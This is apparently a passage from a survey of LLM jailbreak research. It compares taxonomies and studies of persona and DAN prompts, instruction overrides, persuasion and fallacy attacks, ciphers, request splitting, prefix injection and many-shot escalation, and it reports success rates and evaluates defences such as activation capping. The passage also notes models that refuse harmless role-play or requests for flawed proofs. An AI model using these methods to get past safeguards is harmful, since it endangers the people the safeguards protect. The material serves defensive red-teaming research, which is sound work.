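Giarrusso and colleagues divide settings into two techniques. "Fictional framing" covers stories, jokes and imagined scenarios. "Benign context framing" covers requests presented as academic research, sociological analysis or a controlled experiment, and includes games as a special case.

A user who asks for a story openly says that it's made up, whereas a user who mentions a research project makes a claim about the real world, which may be true. Damianakis and Psounis separate the two for roughly this reason, putting fictional worlds under scenario framing and real-world purposes under social engineering. A story gives a company nothing to verify, but the company can ask a researcher to verify their identity and employer.

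Both kinds of setting exploit the model's training to be helpful, which makes them a clear case of competing objectives. A model that refused every dark subject would fail many legitimate users, such as novelists writing villains and people who study extremism.

A weakness of fiction for attackers is that stories rarely need working details. A model can write a laboratory scene without giving a single correct quantity, which leaves the attacker without a usable recipe. Whether that counts as a successful jailbreak depends on the scoring. Maple and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, which argues that pass-or-fail scoring overstates attacks when a response avoids refusing but contains little useful harmful information. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks but left one, a content-framing attack, out of their numerical results because of a limitation in their evaluator.

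### Special permission and cancelled rules

An attacker can claim authority by stating that the model is running in a developer or administrator mode, or that somebody has already jailbroken it. An attacker can also order the model to disregard its earlier instructions, a strategy that MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* calls "instruction override". Giarrusso and colleagues classify the statements as privilege escalation and the order as a goal-conflicting attack. They also count writing a request in capitals as privilege escalation, because it imitates the look of a command.

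These techniques exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions. Developers set up their products by giving the model instructions about its own behaviour, so it can't ignore all such instructions. Whether it should follow one depends on who gave it. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several companies' documents as a ranking of authority, with hard rules from the company that trained the model at the top, followed by the platform's system prompt, the application developer's prompt and the user's message. Web pages and other retrieved documents have no authority.

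On this ladder, text gets its authority from the channel it arrives through, so a user who claims to be the developer still has only a user's authority. In principle, this makes claimed authority easier to train against than fiction, because the model can apply a general rule instead of judging what a story needs.

The rule can still fail because a model receives all its channels as one stream of text, divided by markers, and an attacker can type something that resembles a marker. Applications can counter this by separating trusted from untrusted text more strictly. Filters can also look for override language, which is fairly conspicuous, but users sometimes cancel instructions for innocent reasons. For example, someone who asked for a summary in French may tell the model to forget that and write in English.

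### What the taxonomies call them

The table matches the names of techniques across taxonomies. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of guardrails, lists personas, hypothetical framing and authority as separate techniques within one category, "Cognitive & Psychological Hacking". The entries for Liu, Yu, Rao, Kang and their colleagues follow the cross-references that Giarrusso and colleagues compiled. A dash means those cross-references give no equivalent.

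| Taxonomy | Persona | Story, game or research setting | Claimed permission or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pretending (character role play) | Pretending | Privilege escalation |
| Yu and colleagues | Defined persona; virtual AI | Imagined scenario; disguised intent; partly joking pretext | — |
| Rao and colleagues | Cognitive hacking | Cognitive hacking | — |
| Kang and colleagues | Virtualization | Virtualization | — |
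| Giarrusso and colleagues | Role play | Fictional framing; benign context framing | Privilege escalation; context ignoring |
| Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | Role-play and templates | Content framing and deception | Direct override patterns |
| *BELLS-O* | Persona / roleplay | Hypothetical framing | Authority and obedience |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Persona | Simulation; fiction and hypotheticals; game or challenge; pretext | Override; authority claim; structural spoofing |

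Some of these names are easy to misread. "Cognitive hacking" covers impersonation and fiction in Rao and colleagues' scheme, while the similar name in *BELLS-O* also covers authority. In the jailbreak taxonomies, "privilege escalation" means that the attacker pretends to have extra rights. In computer security, the term has an older meaning, that the attacker actually gains extra rights on a system. MITRE uses it in that older sense for attackers who jailbreak a model to use its tools.

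The categories in different taxonomies also match less closely than a table suggests. When an attacker tells the model that it has entered a special mode, Giarrusso and colleagues classify the prompt as privilege escalation, but Damianakis and Psounis classify it as scenario framing because the text describes a change in the model's situation. Groupings can also differ within a single document. In the MLCommons taxonomy, Maple and colleagues describe persona assignment and override commands together when they set out its scope, but put them in separate categories in the finished tree.

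### "Do Anything Now"

The "Do Anything Now" prompts, or DAN, show why personas and overrides are hard to separate. The first versions circulated on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Users told the model to play an AI called DAN that had broken free of its usual restrictions. As OpenAI changed its models, users posted revised, numbered versions. One from early 2023 gave the character points that it would lose by refusing. Some versions asked for two answers to each question, one from ChatGPT and one from DAN.

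The versions all combine a persona with an order to ignore the model's rules. A plausible reason is that a bare order to ignore the rules conflicts openly with the model's training, but when the lack of rules is part of a character, the model can follow the order by portraying that character accurately, which its training encourages.

The taxonomies differ in how they classify DAN prompts, which combine a persona with an override. Giarrusso and colleagues call this combination fictional framing with elements of goal-conflicting attacks, even though their role-play category has a variant for virtual AIs. Damianakis and Psounis's rules would give a typical DAN prompt one label for the persona and another for the override, plus a third if it also forbade refusals. MLCommons allows only one label, so an annotator has to decide which part dominates.

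Giarrusso and colleagues (2025) also report how well DAN worked in their Sapienza challenge, in which 48 master's students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model trained on Italian and English. DAN succeeded in 7 of 22 uses (31.8%), compared with 185 of 1,364 conversations overall (13.6%). It succeeded at least once on each of the four tasks where students tried it. Giarrusso and colleagues call it the most effective composite strategy in the challenge, after excluding one task on which attacks succeeded unusually often.

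Twenty-two uses is a very small sample. Even if each use were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 53%. The real uncertainty is greater because the students took the same course, worked from closely related templates and attacked the same model. The result suggests that DAN still worked on at least one small model in 2025, but it is very weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

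### Personas inside the model

Until recently, researchers knew that persona prompts worked but knew little about what they did to the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined this in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts for 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and asked each character the same 240 questions. For each character, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) over the answers that were sufficiently in character. This gave each character a vector, or position, in a common space.

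In all three models, the main difference between characters was how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. Reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. Lu and colleagues defined a direction that captures this difference:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across the characters

Lu and colleagues then applied the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama without assistant training, where it already promoted helpful human roles such as therapist and consultant. They infer that the assistant persona is built largely from characters the model learned in pre-training, and that later training ties the model to that persona only loosely.

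To test jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from an existing dataset. The personas drew harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a persona, similar questions drew them 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. However, the test favoured the attacker. The dataset's personas were likely to comply, such as an extremist who promotes violence, and they put them in the system prompt, which ordinary users of a closed chatbot can't edit. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, so these rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

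Lu and colleagues then pushed the activations directly towards the assistant end, which made harmful responses much rarer. This is evidence that the axis affects behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it. The models usually still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama played an extremist who wanted to disrupt businesses, it recommended boycotts, where it had previously recommended vandalism.

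However, a character's distance from the assistant only partly predicts harmful behaviour. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a character in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The model complied more often when the character was further from the assistant, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant role seems to make bad behaviour possible, and the choice of character then matters a great deal.

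They built a defence from this, called activation capping. It leaves the model alone unless its activations fall too far from the assistant end:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the activation's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5 and one at 7 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

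Capping cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary. Since at least 65% of the attacks worked originally, even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter of them working. Lu and colleagues also chose the best of many settings using the same evaluations, so the figure may be somewhat inflated. Capping also requires control of the model's internals, so a developer can use it on a hosted model, but anyone running an open model can switch it off.

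*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a test on one long conversation with Qwen 3 32B, with capping applied only while the model wrote its replies. The replies stayed close to the assistant persona, but the model's representation of the user's messages hardly changed. During those messages, the axis seems to describe the user rather than the model's persona. A monitor for persona shifts might therefore have to check activations while the model writes its reply, because activations during the prompt could be misleading.

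In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on answers that showed a particular character, such as an evil one. Prompts that suited this character then made the models much easier to jailbreak, even though the prompts contained no role-play keywords or explicit unsafe requests. The internal patterns they triggered overlapped with those from the character training. The finding applies only to models trained to have a bad character, but it shows that an attack can work through a persona without containing anything an annotator would label as role-play.

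### Why role-play is hard to ban

Refusing all role-play would be the simplest defence, but it would do more harm than good. People use personas to practise job interviews, learn languages and play games, and companies routinely give their chatbots names and personalities. Many jailbreaks use role-play, but jailbreaks can be a tiny share of all role-play, so a filter that blocked all of it could refuse mostly legitimate requests.

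A ban on role-play could block far more harmless conversations than attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are jailbreak attempts, that half of those use role-play, and that 5% of the other conversations use it harmlessly. Role-play would then appear in 50 attacks and 4,995 harmless conversations, so a ban would block about 100 harmless conversations for every attack it stopped. It would also miss the 50 attacks that don't use role-play.

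Combinations of features are much better evidence. If 40 of those 50 attacks also told the model that it had no rules, and only 10 of the harmless conversations did, then 80% of the conversations with both features would be attacks. The real proportions will differ, but this is a reason for filters to consider the persona, any override and the underlying request together. A filter trained mostly on famous templates like DAN may also learn to react to the persona, even though the override was more informative.

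Maple and colleagues warn that a model trained to reject anything that looks like role-play may also reject benign prompts. Testers would notice this only if they included harmless stories and personas and counted how many the model refused.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove this difficulty. Lu and colleagues also simulated conversations without jailbreak attempts, and found that models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that caused drift. An alarm based on the axis would therefore go off for some distressed users and some novelists. Capping might help the distressed users, since it prevented harmful replies in some of the simulated conversations. Its effect on the novelists is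 unknown, because none of the four capability benchmarks tested fiction or role-play.

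## Persuasion and fallacy attacks

In a persuasion attack, the attacker gives the model a reason to comply, using an argument, an emotional appeal or social pressure. The attacker doesn't need to invent a character, story or special mode. Someone who wants to know how to open a locked door might write that they have locked themselves out and left the stove on. A person who really is locked out could send the same message, so persuasive language alone is weak evidence of bad intent.

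"Fallacy attack" has two meanings. It can mean that the user argues from a false premise, or by a faulty inference, towards a harmful conclusion. It can also mean that the user asks for something deliberately false and the model supplies something true instead. The two share little beyond the name, and a model could resist one and fail on the other.

### Forty techniques from social science

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy on research into how people influence one another, in fields such as psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, whereas most jailbreak taxonomies start from jailbreaks. It lists forty techniques, each with a definition and an example, such as persuading someone to stop smoking.

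| Strategy | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Information | Evidence; logical appeal |
| Credibility | Expert endorsement; non-expert testimonial; authority endorsement |
| Norms | Social proof; injunctive norms |
| Commitment | Foot-in-the-door; door-in-the-face; public commitment |
| Relationship | Alliance building; compliments; shared values; relationship leverage; loyalty appeals |
| Exchange | Favours; negotiation |
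| Appraisal | Encouragement; affirmation |
| Emotion | Positive appeal; negative appeal; storytelling |
| Information bias | Anchoring; priming; framing; confirmation bias |
| Linguistic style | Reciprocity; compensation |
| Scarcity | Limited supply; time pressure |
| Reflection | Reflective thinking |
| Threat | Threats |
| Deception | False promises; misrepresentation; false information |
| Social sabotage | Rumours; social punishment; creating dependency; exploiting weakness; discouragement |

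Zeng and colleagues count thirteen strategies, and Giarrusso and colleagues repeat the figure, but the original table has fifteen rows. The last three are "unethical", meaning that they leave the persuaded person worse off, and the other twelve are "ethical". This division is of little use for jailbreaks, because an appeal to evidence counts as ethical even when the attacker wants instructions for a bomb.

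A list drawn from social science can include techniques that nobody has yet posted on a jailbreak forum, as well as some with no obvious use against a chatbot, such as public commitment. Others, like foot-in-the-door (making a small request to prepare for a larger one), need several turns. Zeng and colleagues tested every technique in a single message and acknowledge that foot-in-the-door depends on earlier conversation, so their results are a poor measure of how well it works.

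### The 2024 experiments

Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a plain request using a named technique. For their first experiment they had GPT-4 write three requests for each of fourteen risk categories in OpenAI's usage policies, and generated twenty rewrites for every combination of request and technique:

42 requests × 40 techniques × 20 rewrites = 33,600 prompts

They sent these to GPT-3.5, which had refused all the plain requests. GPT-4 graded each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some risk categories. Threats generally did worse. The best technique varied with the hazard. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal practice and less well for political campaigning. Negative emotional appeals showed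 the opposite pattern. But each of these comparisons rests on only three requests, so one unusual request could change the result considerably.

The second experiment used fifty requests and five models. The team tried the forty techniques on each request one after another until one succeeded, and called each full pass a trial. Within ten trials, they succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, and 94% with GPT-3.5. They had no success with two early Claude models in three trials.

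These percentages count requests, whereas most attack success rates count prompts, and ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance p of success, a very small p would be enough to reach 92%:

1 − (1 − p)^400 = 0.92, so p ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

Real prompts differ and are not independent, and in the first experiment some techniques did far better than this on GPT-3.5. Still, the 92% is not the share of persuasive prompts that worked.

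Zeng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because attacks succeeded in fewer trials on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. After three trials, the success rates were 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5. This difference of one request in fifty is too small to support the idea.

Rewriting a prompt to add an appeal can also change the request itself. Some of the published examples use mild wording, such as asking for a high-level description. The team compared persuasive prompts with blunt ones, so part of the effect may have come from the milder request. Testing the milder wording without an appeal would have separated the two effects.

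### Persuasion tests in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers often reused only part of the list. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) applies the five most effective techniques to 520 harmful requests, and *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) applies a top five to 200 requests. Using techniques that have already worked produces a strong attack, but it doesn't test whether any of the other thirty-five would work better on a newer model. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) addresses this more directly by rewriting each request with each of several persuasive principles and comparing how susceptible different models are to each principle. The single-message limitation has lasted longer. According to *PsychJail* (2026), work on persuasion still mostly tests fixed templates rather than attackers that learn to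 choose their tactics over several turns.

The largest recent test, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), covers three Anthropic models. Franco used an attacker model to write one persuasive prompt for each of 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated it a success. For comparison, Franco ran a tree search, in which the attacker model tries several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising.

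| Model | Persuasion, all prompts | Persuasion, answered prompts only | Tree search, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 3.07% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 0.69% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 9.50% | 8.75% |

The middle column leaves out prompts that got an empty response. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the most vulnerable to persuasion. A single persuasive prompt worked on it nearly as often as a full search.

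Part of the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. A generally stronger attacker should have improved the tree search by a similar factor. It didn't, which suggests that Fable 5.1 is weaker against persuasion, but the newer attacker could also be especially good at writing persuasive prompts. Franco treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the gap comes from the attacker.

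It is also unclear how much of this is persuasion in the original sense. Franco says these prompts use authority, role-play and hypotheticals, but Zeng and colleagues distinguished persuasion from role-play and imaginary scenes, and found that fewer than 10% of their prompts overlapped with such methods. Franco describes Fable 5.1 as weak against plausible professional framings, such as a researcher studying coercion or a novelist writing a violent scene. Most taxonomies would call the novelist's request fictional framing, so the 7.63% probably mixes several techniques.

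In 2024, none of the 6,000 persuasive prompts tried on each of the two Claude models succeeded. In the 2026 test, 597 of 7,826 succeeded against Fable 5.1. These results don't form a trend, since the requests, judges and attackers all differed, but they give a reason not to assume that resistance carries over from one model to the next.

### Arguments with a faulty step

The first kind of fallacy attack is easiest to see in a harmless argument:

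*Plants need water to live. So the more water a plant gets, the healthier it will be. My cactus should therefore have a litre a day.*

The second sentence wrongly moves from "some water is necessary" to "more water is always better". The mistake can also be in a premise. If cacti came from rainforests, and all rainforest plants needed daily watering, a cactus would need daily watering. That inference is valid, but cacti don't come from rainforests. A model that accepts either argument will write a watering schedule that kills the plant. In an attack, the conclusion is that some harmful act is safe or justified, or that the model ought to help with it.

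*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses "fallacy attack" in this sense. In one of its cases, the user presents a pseudoscientific plan for training animals by domination, and the model helps with it despite the cruelty involved.

The benchmark contains 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, each with three to ten turns, across 22 scenarios that include healthcare, employment and sport. For each dialogue, a human annotator started with a scenario, a type of harm and one of seven attack methods. The annotator wrote the opening message and then talked to GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, adapting each message to the previous reply. Other annotators and outside experts reviewed the results.

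The table gives the seven methods with their success rates on four models, in per cent.

| Method | What the user does | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose reverse | Uses negation or inversion, for example turning good advice into its opposite | 78 | 72 | 69 | 81 |
| Topic change | Moves gradually from a harmless subject to a harmful one | 46 | 46 | 48 | 64 |
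| Fallacy attack | Argues from false premises or with false logic | 54 | 39 | 57 | 41 |
| Role play | Gives the model a role and relies on it to stay in character | 40 | 40 | 46 | 51 |
| Scene construct | Presents the request as protective or beneficial | 27 | 25 | 46 | 51 |
| Probing question | Escalates a sensitive subject to test the model's limits | 38 | 30 | 44 | 35 |
| Reference attack | Hides the subject behind neutral descriptions and pronouns | 29 | 22 | 46 | 35 |

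Purpose reverse ranks first on every model in the table, but the order of the other methods is much less certain. Elsewhere, Cao and colleagues name fallacy attacks, purpose reverse and role play as the most effective methods and say topic change has minimal effect. In the table, topic change beats role play on all four models and fallacy attacks on two. That other ranking came from safety scores on a different group of models, with only GPT-4o in common, so the choice of models seems to affect the order considerably.

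The rates are also high partly because of the scoring. A judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main results, scored every turn from 1 to 10 on whether the model identified the risk, handled it well and stayed consistent. The lowest turn score became the dialogue's score, and anything below 7 counted as a successful attack. A model could therefore fail by overlooking a risk in one turn, even if it gave no usable harmful information, and longer dialogues had more chances to fail. Zeng and colleagues counted only the most harmful responses, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. The table also omits results for the same requests without an attack, so it doesn't show how much each method added.

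For fallacy attacks, Cao and colleagues found that safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and then fell clearly after the fourth. They attribute this to the build-up of misleading context. But the annotators were steering each conversation towards harm, so the later requests may simply have been more harmful. One could test this by sending the final message with and without the earlier conversation.

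The models under test also received the earlier conversation as a recorded dialogue, with replies written by another model. This gives every model the same test, but a model that would have rejected the false premise in the second turn may have to continue from a history in which the other model accepted it.

### Requests for a false answer

Cao and colleagues credit the fallacy attack to *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers* (2024), by Zhou, Zou and colleagues, but that paper describes the second kind. In this kind of attack, the user asks the model for a wrong answer that looks right, rather than making a faulty argument.

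Zhou and colleagues argue that language models are bad at writing convincing wrong answers. To do so, a model has to work out the right answer, avoid it, and make another look plausible. They tested GPT-3.5 on 400 questions from four benchmarks in mathematics, logic and common-sense reasoning. When they asked for deliberately wrong solutions, the model's answers were correct almost as often as when they asked for right ones. For example, when asked for a wrong way to add 1/2 and 1/3, it correctly reached 5/6, then declared that one of its steps was mistaken and that the sum should be "5/6, not 5/6".

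This could become a safety problem because a request for false information looks harmless, so a model may agree to answer. If it can't invent a convincing falsehood, it may give true information that it would otherwise have withheld. The attack succeeded 73% to 90% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Vicuna 7B, and 24% of the time on Llama 3 8B. For each request, Zhou and colleagues tried three versions and kept the most harmful response, which raises the rates.

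Llama 3 resisted the attack better because it tended to refuse any request for false content, including a fallacious proof of a mathematical theorem. Such refusals block the attack, but they also prevent a teacher from getting a flawed proof for students to correct.

The evidence for the weakness is stronger in arithmetic than in harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues could check the arithmetic against known answers. For harmful requests, they measured whether the model refused and how harmful GPT-4 judged the response, but not whether the information was correct, so a confident but useless answer could have scored well. The models tested all date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model that could write a convincing wrong answer on demand would not have the claimed weakness.

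The two kinds of fallacy attack need different defences. To resist a faulty argument, the model has to check the user's premises and reasoning. A request for a false answer may contain no errors to correct, so the model has to check what its answer would reveal if it were true.

### Where the boundaries blur

Suppose a user falsely claims to be a locksmith and asks how to open a particular lock. This is persuasion, because the claim gives the model a reason to help. It also relies on authority, and it is role-play in the everyday sense, since the user is playing a part. The taxonomies divide these up differently:

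- Zeng and colleagues would file it under deception, as misrepresentation. Their own published example of that technique is a user who claims expertise in forensic science.
- Giarrusso and colleagues have a persuasion category for appeals to real or invented authority, such as domain experts. If the locksmith says the answer is for a research project, however, benign context framing fits too, and that belongs to their family for impersonation and fiction.
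- Damianakis and Psounis would call it social engineering, because the attacker claims the role.

An annotator can reduce the confusion by asking who has the role and where the authority comes from. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, classify a claim to be the system's administrator as privilege escalation, because the user claims control over the model itself. But no rule about wording can establish that the locksmith is lying, because a real locksmith could send the same message. "Misrepresentation" therefore depends on a fact outside the prompt.

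Fallacy attacks have the same problem. Someone who sincerely believes that natural remedies are always safe may use that premise to justify a dangerous dose, and the text could be identical to an attacker's. SafeDialBench can't show whether a detector would tell the two apart, because its annotators wrote every false premise as part of an attack. The difference may not matter much for the model's reply, since the model should correct the premise either way, but it matters a great deal to a company that counts attacks or closes attackers' accounts.

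The first kind of fallacy attack is also hard to separate from persuasion. Zeng and colleagues define a logical appeal as using logic or a logical format to influence someone, which covers bad arguments as well as good ones. A premise the user knows to be false could instead go under false information, within deception. Giarrusso and colleagues have no category for fallacies, and most would fit their category for logical and evidential persuasion. Applying a separate label requires knowing the subject well enough to find the mistake, which is harder than noticing that a prompt contains an argument.

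Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may work by persuading the model, which would make persuasion useless as a category of jailbreak. Their evidence comes from adding a system prompt saying that the model was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. On GPT-3.5, this cut the success rate of persuasion attacks from 94% to 12%, and that of optimised strings of gibberish from 86% to zero. A simpler explanation is that a reminder about right and wrong makes a model more cautious whatever the attack.

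In the MLCommons tree, the closest match for persuasion is Content Framing and Deception. Judging by its name, this category should cover the false locksmith and probably most misleading arguments. But the prompts from Zeng and colleagues are also automated rewrites of plain requests, and automated paraphrases have their own leaf in a different family. An annotator would have to decide whether the added appeal or the rewording is the dominant mechanism. If persuasion belongs under Content Framing and Deception, version 1.0 of the benchmark has no published result for it, because Maple and colleagues left that category's attack out of their figures.

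## Attacks that change the form, load or order of a request

An attacker can change only how a request is presented, without adding a story or an argument. They might misspell it, translate it, hide it among other tasks or spread it over a conversation. The disguised request must be unfamiliar enough to get past the safeguards but clear enough for the model to carry out, and many attempts fail one of these conditions.

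### Changing the form

The smallest changes are to spelling. Giarrusso and colleagues use "surface obfuscation" for altered text that people can still read, such as words with missing vowels or with look-alike letters from another alphabet. "Token splitting" means breaking words up with punctuation or spaces. Both get past filters that search for particular words. They can also confuse a classifier, because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens from the correct one. The model has to recover the intended word from context, so an attack can fail if the misspelling is too heavy. Developers can reverse many of these changes by normalising the text (converting look-alike characters and removing stray symbols) before filtering it.

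An attacker can also reword a request with synonyms, euphemisms or a different sentence structure, and normalising the text doesn't help against this. According to Maple and colleagues, rewording exploits refusal rules and simple classifiers that depend on specific word patterns. The model can easily understand the reworded request because it is in ordinary language. But each substitution can shift the meaning, and a euphemism vague enough to pass may get an answer to a milder question. A safeguard based on the meaning of the text should treat the original and the paraphrase alike.

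The attacker can also translate the request into a low-resource language, which has little text available for training and may have even fewer examples of refusals. The model must know the language well enough to understand the request and write a useful answer, so its answers may be least useful in the languages where its safeguards are weakest. A provider can't treat use of the language as a warning sign, because its speakers also use it for ordinary questions.

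Ciphers and encodings such as Base64, which replace readable text with a code, are the standard example of mismatched generalisation. A filter that checks only plain language misses the encoded request. The model has to decode the request, act on it and sometimes encode its reply, and a mistake at any step can spoil the answer. A provider can decode standard codes before filtering. An attacker can get around this by inventing a code, but then has to explain it to the model, and the explanation is conspicuous.

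A wrapper puts the request inside a structure, such as a code comment or a field in JSON, a common data format. The request can stay readable, but a safeguard trained on conversation may miss it because it looks like data to process. The model only needs to know the format, which it has usually seen often in pre-training. The technique fails if a filter checks the text inside the structure or the completed output.

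The MLCommons tree puts wrappers and encodings in one family, Encoding Abuse, although a wrapper may encode nothing. The difference seems to matter, since wrappers drew unsafe responses more than twice as often as encodings in the October 2026 benchmark by Maple and colleagues.

### The capability threshold

A coded request works only on a model that can decode it. Maple and colleagues, citing work on ciphers by Yuan and colleagues, describe this as a capability threshold. A model below the threshold gives a harmless reply only because it fails to decode the request, while a model above it will probably comply if its safety training never included requests in that form.

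If an undecoded request never produces a harmful answer, the attack success rate has two parts:

attack success rate = share of requests decoded × share of decoded requests answered unsafely

Suppose a small model decodes 10% of coded requests and answers 80% of those unsafely. Its attack success rate is 8%. A larger model decodes 95% and answers 10% of those unsafely, for a rate of 9.5%. The small model looks slightly safer, although it complies with most of the harmful requests it understands. If its next version decoded 95% of requests and its safety training stayed the same, the rate would rise to 76%.

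Testers can check whether a model can decode an encoded attack by sending it harmless requests in the same code. If the model answers few of them correctly, its low attack success rate is weak evidence that its safeguards work. Harmless requests in plain language would show whether the model refuses everything, but not whether it can read the code.

Maple and colleagues suggest that the threshold may explain the low success of encoding attacks in their benchmark. Outsiders can't check this, because MLCommons withholds each system's results by attack category. The team's selection of attacks may also have weakened the effect. They tried different settings of each attack on three development models and kept the most successful settings. Two of those models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, are small, so this process would have tended to exclude codes too hard for small models.

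The judge that scores the responses must also be able to read encoded replies, or it may count a harmful one as safe. The MLCommons evaluator therefore looks for encoded replies and decodes them before scoring, but Maple and colleagues still list failures at this step as one possible reason why some models appeared safer under attack than without it.

A guardrail is often a smaller model than the one it protects, because it has to screen every message using little compute. If a request is written in a code that the main model can decode but the guardrail can't, it will get past the guardrail. Making the main model more capable can widen this gap, so someone has to extend the safeguards deliberately. This is consistent with Davies, who attributes recent improvements in safeguards to effort and investment rather than model capability.

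### Overloading the model

A distractor attack surrounds the harmful request with harmless tasks instead of disguising it. Giarrusso and colleagues classify this as cognitive overload, on the theory that a complicated prompt diverts the model's attention from its safety constraints. The psychological language is only an analogy. A simpler possible explanation is that safety training contained few prompts with one harmful item in a long list of tasks.

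Context saturation takes this further by using a prompt that approaches the limit of what the model can process. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, point out that developers often train refusals on short, single-turn conversations, which may leave very long inputs less well covered. But for the attack to work, the model still has to find the harmful request and answer it properly, and extra text that makes it lose track of its safety rules may make it lose track of the request as well. Length alone is a poor signal for a filter, because people paste in contracts and whole books for ordinary reasons.

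In a splitting attack, the attacker divides a request into fragments that look harmless separately and asks the model to recombine them. Some versions restate the request as a mathematical or logical problem with several steps. A filter that examines the fragments one at a time may miss the harm, because the request is complete only after the model has combined them. This is hard for the model to do, so the capability threshold applies here as much as it does to ciphers. The defender can still check the answer, which has to contain the harmful information in some usable form.

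Splitting, in the sense used here, breaks up a request and may leave every word intact. It is easy to confuse with token splitting, which breaks up words but keeps the request in one place. Giarrusso and colleagues put the two in different families, and so does MLCommons, which files recombined fragments under "fragment assembly". Long contexts have no category of their own in the MLCommons tree.

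Giarrusso and colleagues also count "indirect task deflection" as overload. In this attack, the user asks for a program or other technical product that would accomplish the harmful aim, rather than asking for the harmful information directly. Such a prompt can be short and simple, so it's hard to see what it overloads. Safeguards miss it when they judge the wording of the task instead of what the finished product would do.

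### Demanded openings

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Prefix injection exploits this. Giarrusso and colleagues define it as adding text that the model takes for part of the conversation so far. In a common variant they mention, the user requires the answer to begin with a particular phrase. Once an answer has begun cooperatively, a refusal is a less natural continuation. A related technique, refusal suppression, forbids the model to refuse.

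The weakness may come from how developers train models to refuse. Li and colleagues cite researchers who call refusal training shallow, meaning that it affects only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, getting past those tokens removes most of the protection. DeRTa, one of four defences that Li and colleagues tested, trains the model to refuse later in an answer as well. But human attackers, who could use any technique, still got past it on 88% of requests, the highest rate for any of the four.

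A demand for a particular opening phrase requires almost no decoding, so even weak models can follow it. The attack fails when the model writes the phrase and then declines anyway, though testers who read only the first words can mistake this for a success. The attack also depends on access, because users of a chat service, like the attackers in Li and colleagues' study, can only ask for the opening and can't write it into the model's answer.

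### Many examples and gradual escalation

Models can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt, without further training. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, then adding the real request at the end. The safeguard may check the final request and miss the effect of the examples before it. The attack requires the model to process a long text and continue its pattern, so it works poorly on models with a small context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). A filter that scans the whole input can detect these prompts fairly easily because they are repetitive.

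Escalation uses real turns of conversation. The attacker starts with something innocent and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, each of which seems a reasonable continuation of the last. A filter that checks each message separately will miss this, because the intent is spread across the conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues note that labels based on hazards give little signal about the intermediate steps, since the harm becomes explicit only late in the conversation.

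For escalation to work, the model has to have access to the earlier conversation and build on its own answers. The attacker also has to reach the harmful content eventually, and a filter on the output may detect it. Each additional turn gives the model or the provider another chance to detect where the conversation is heading.

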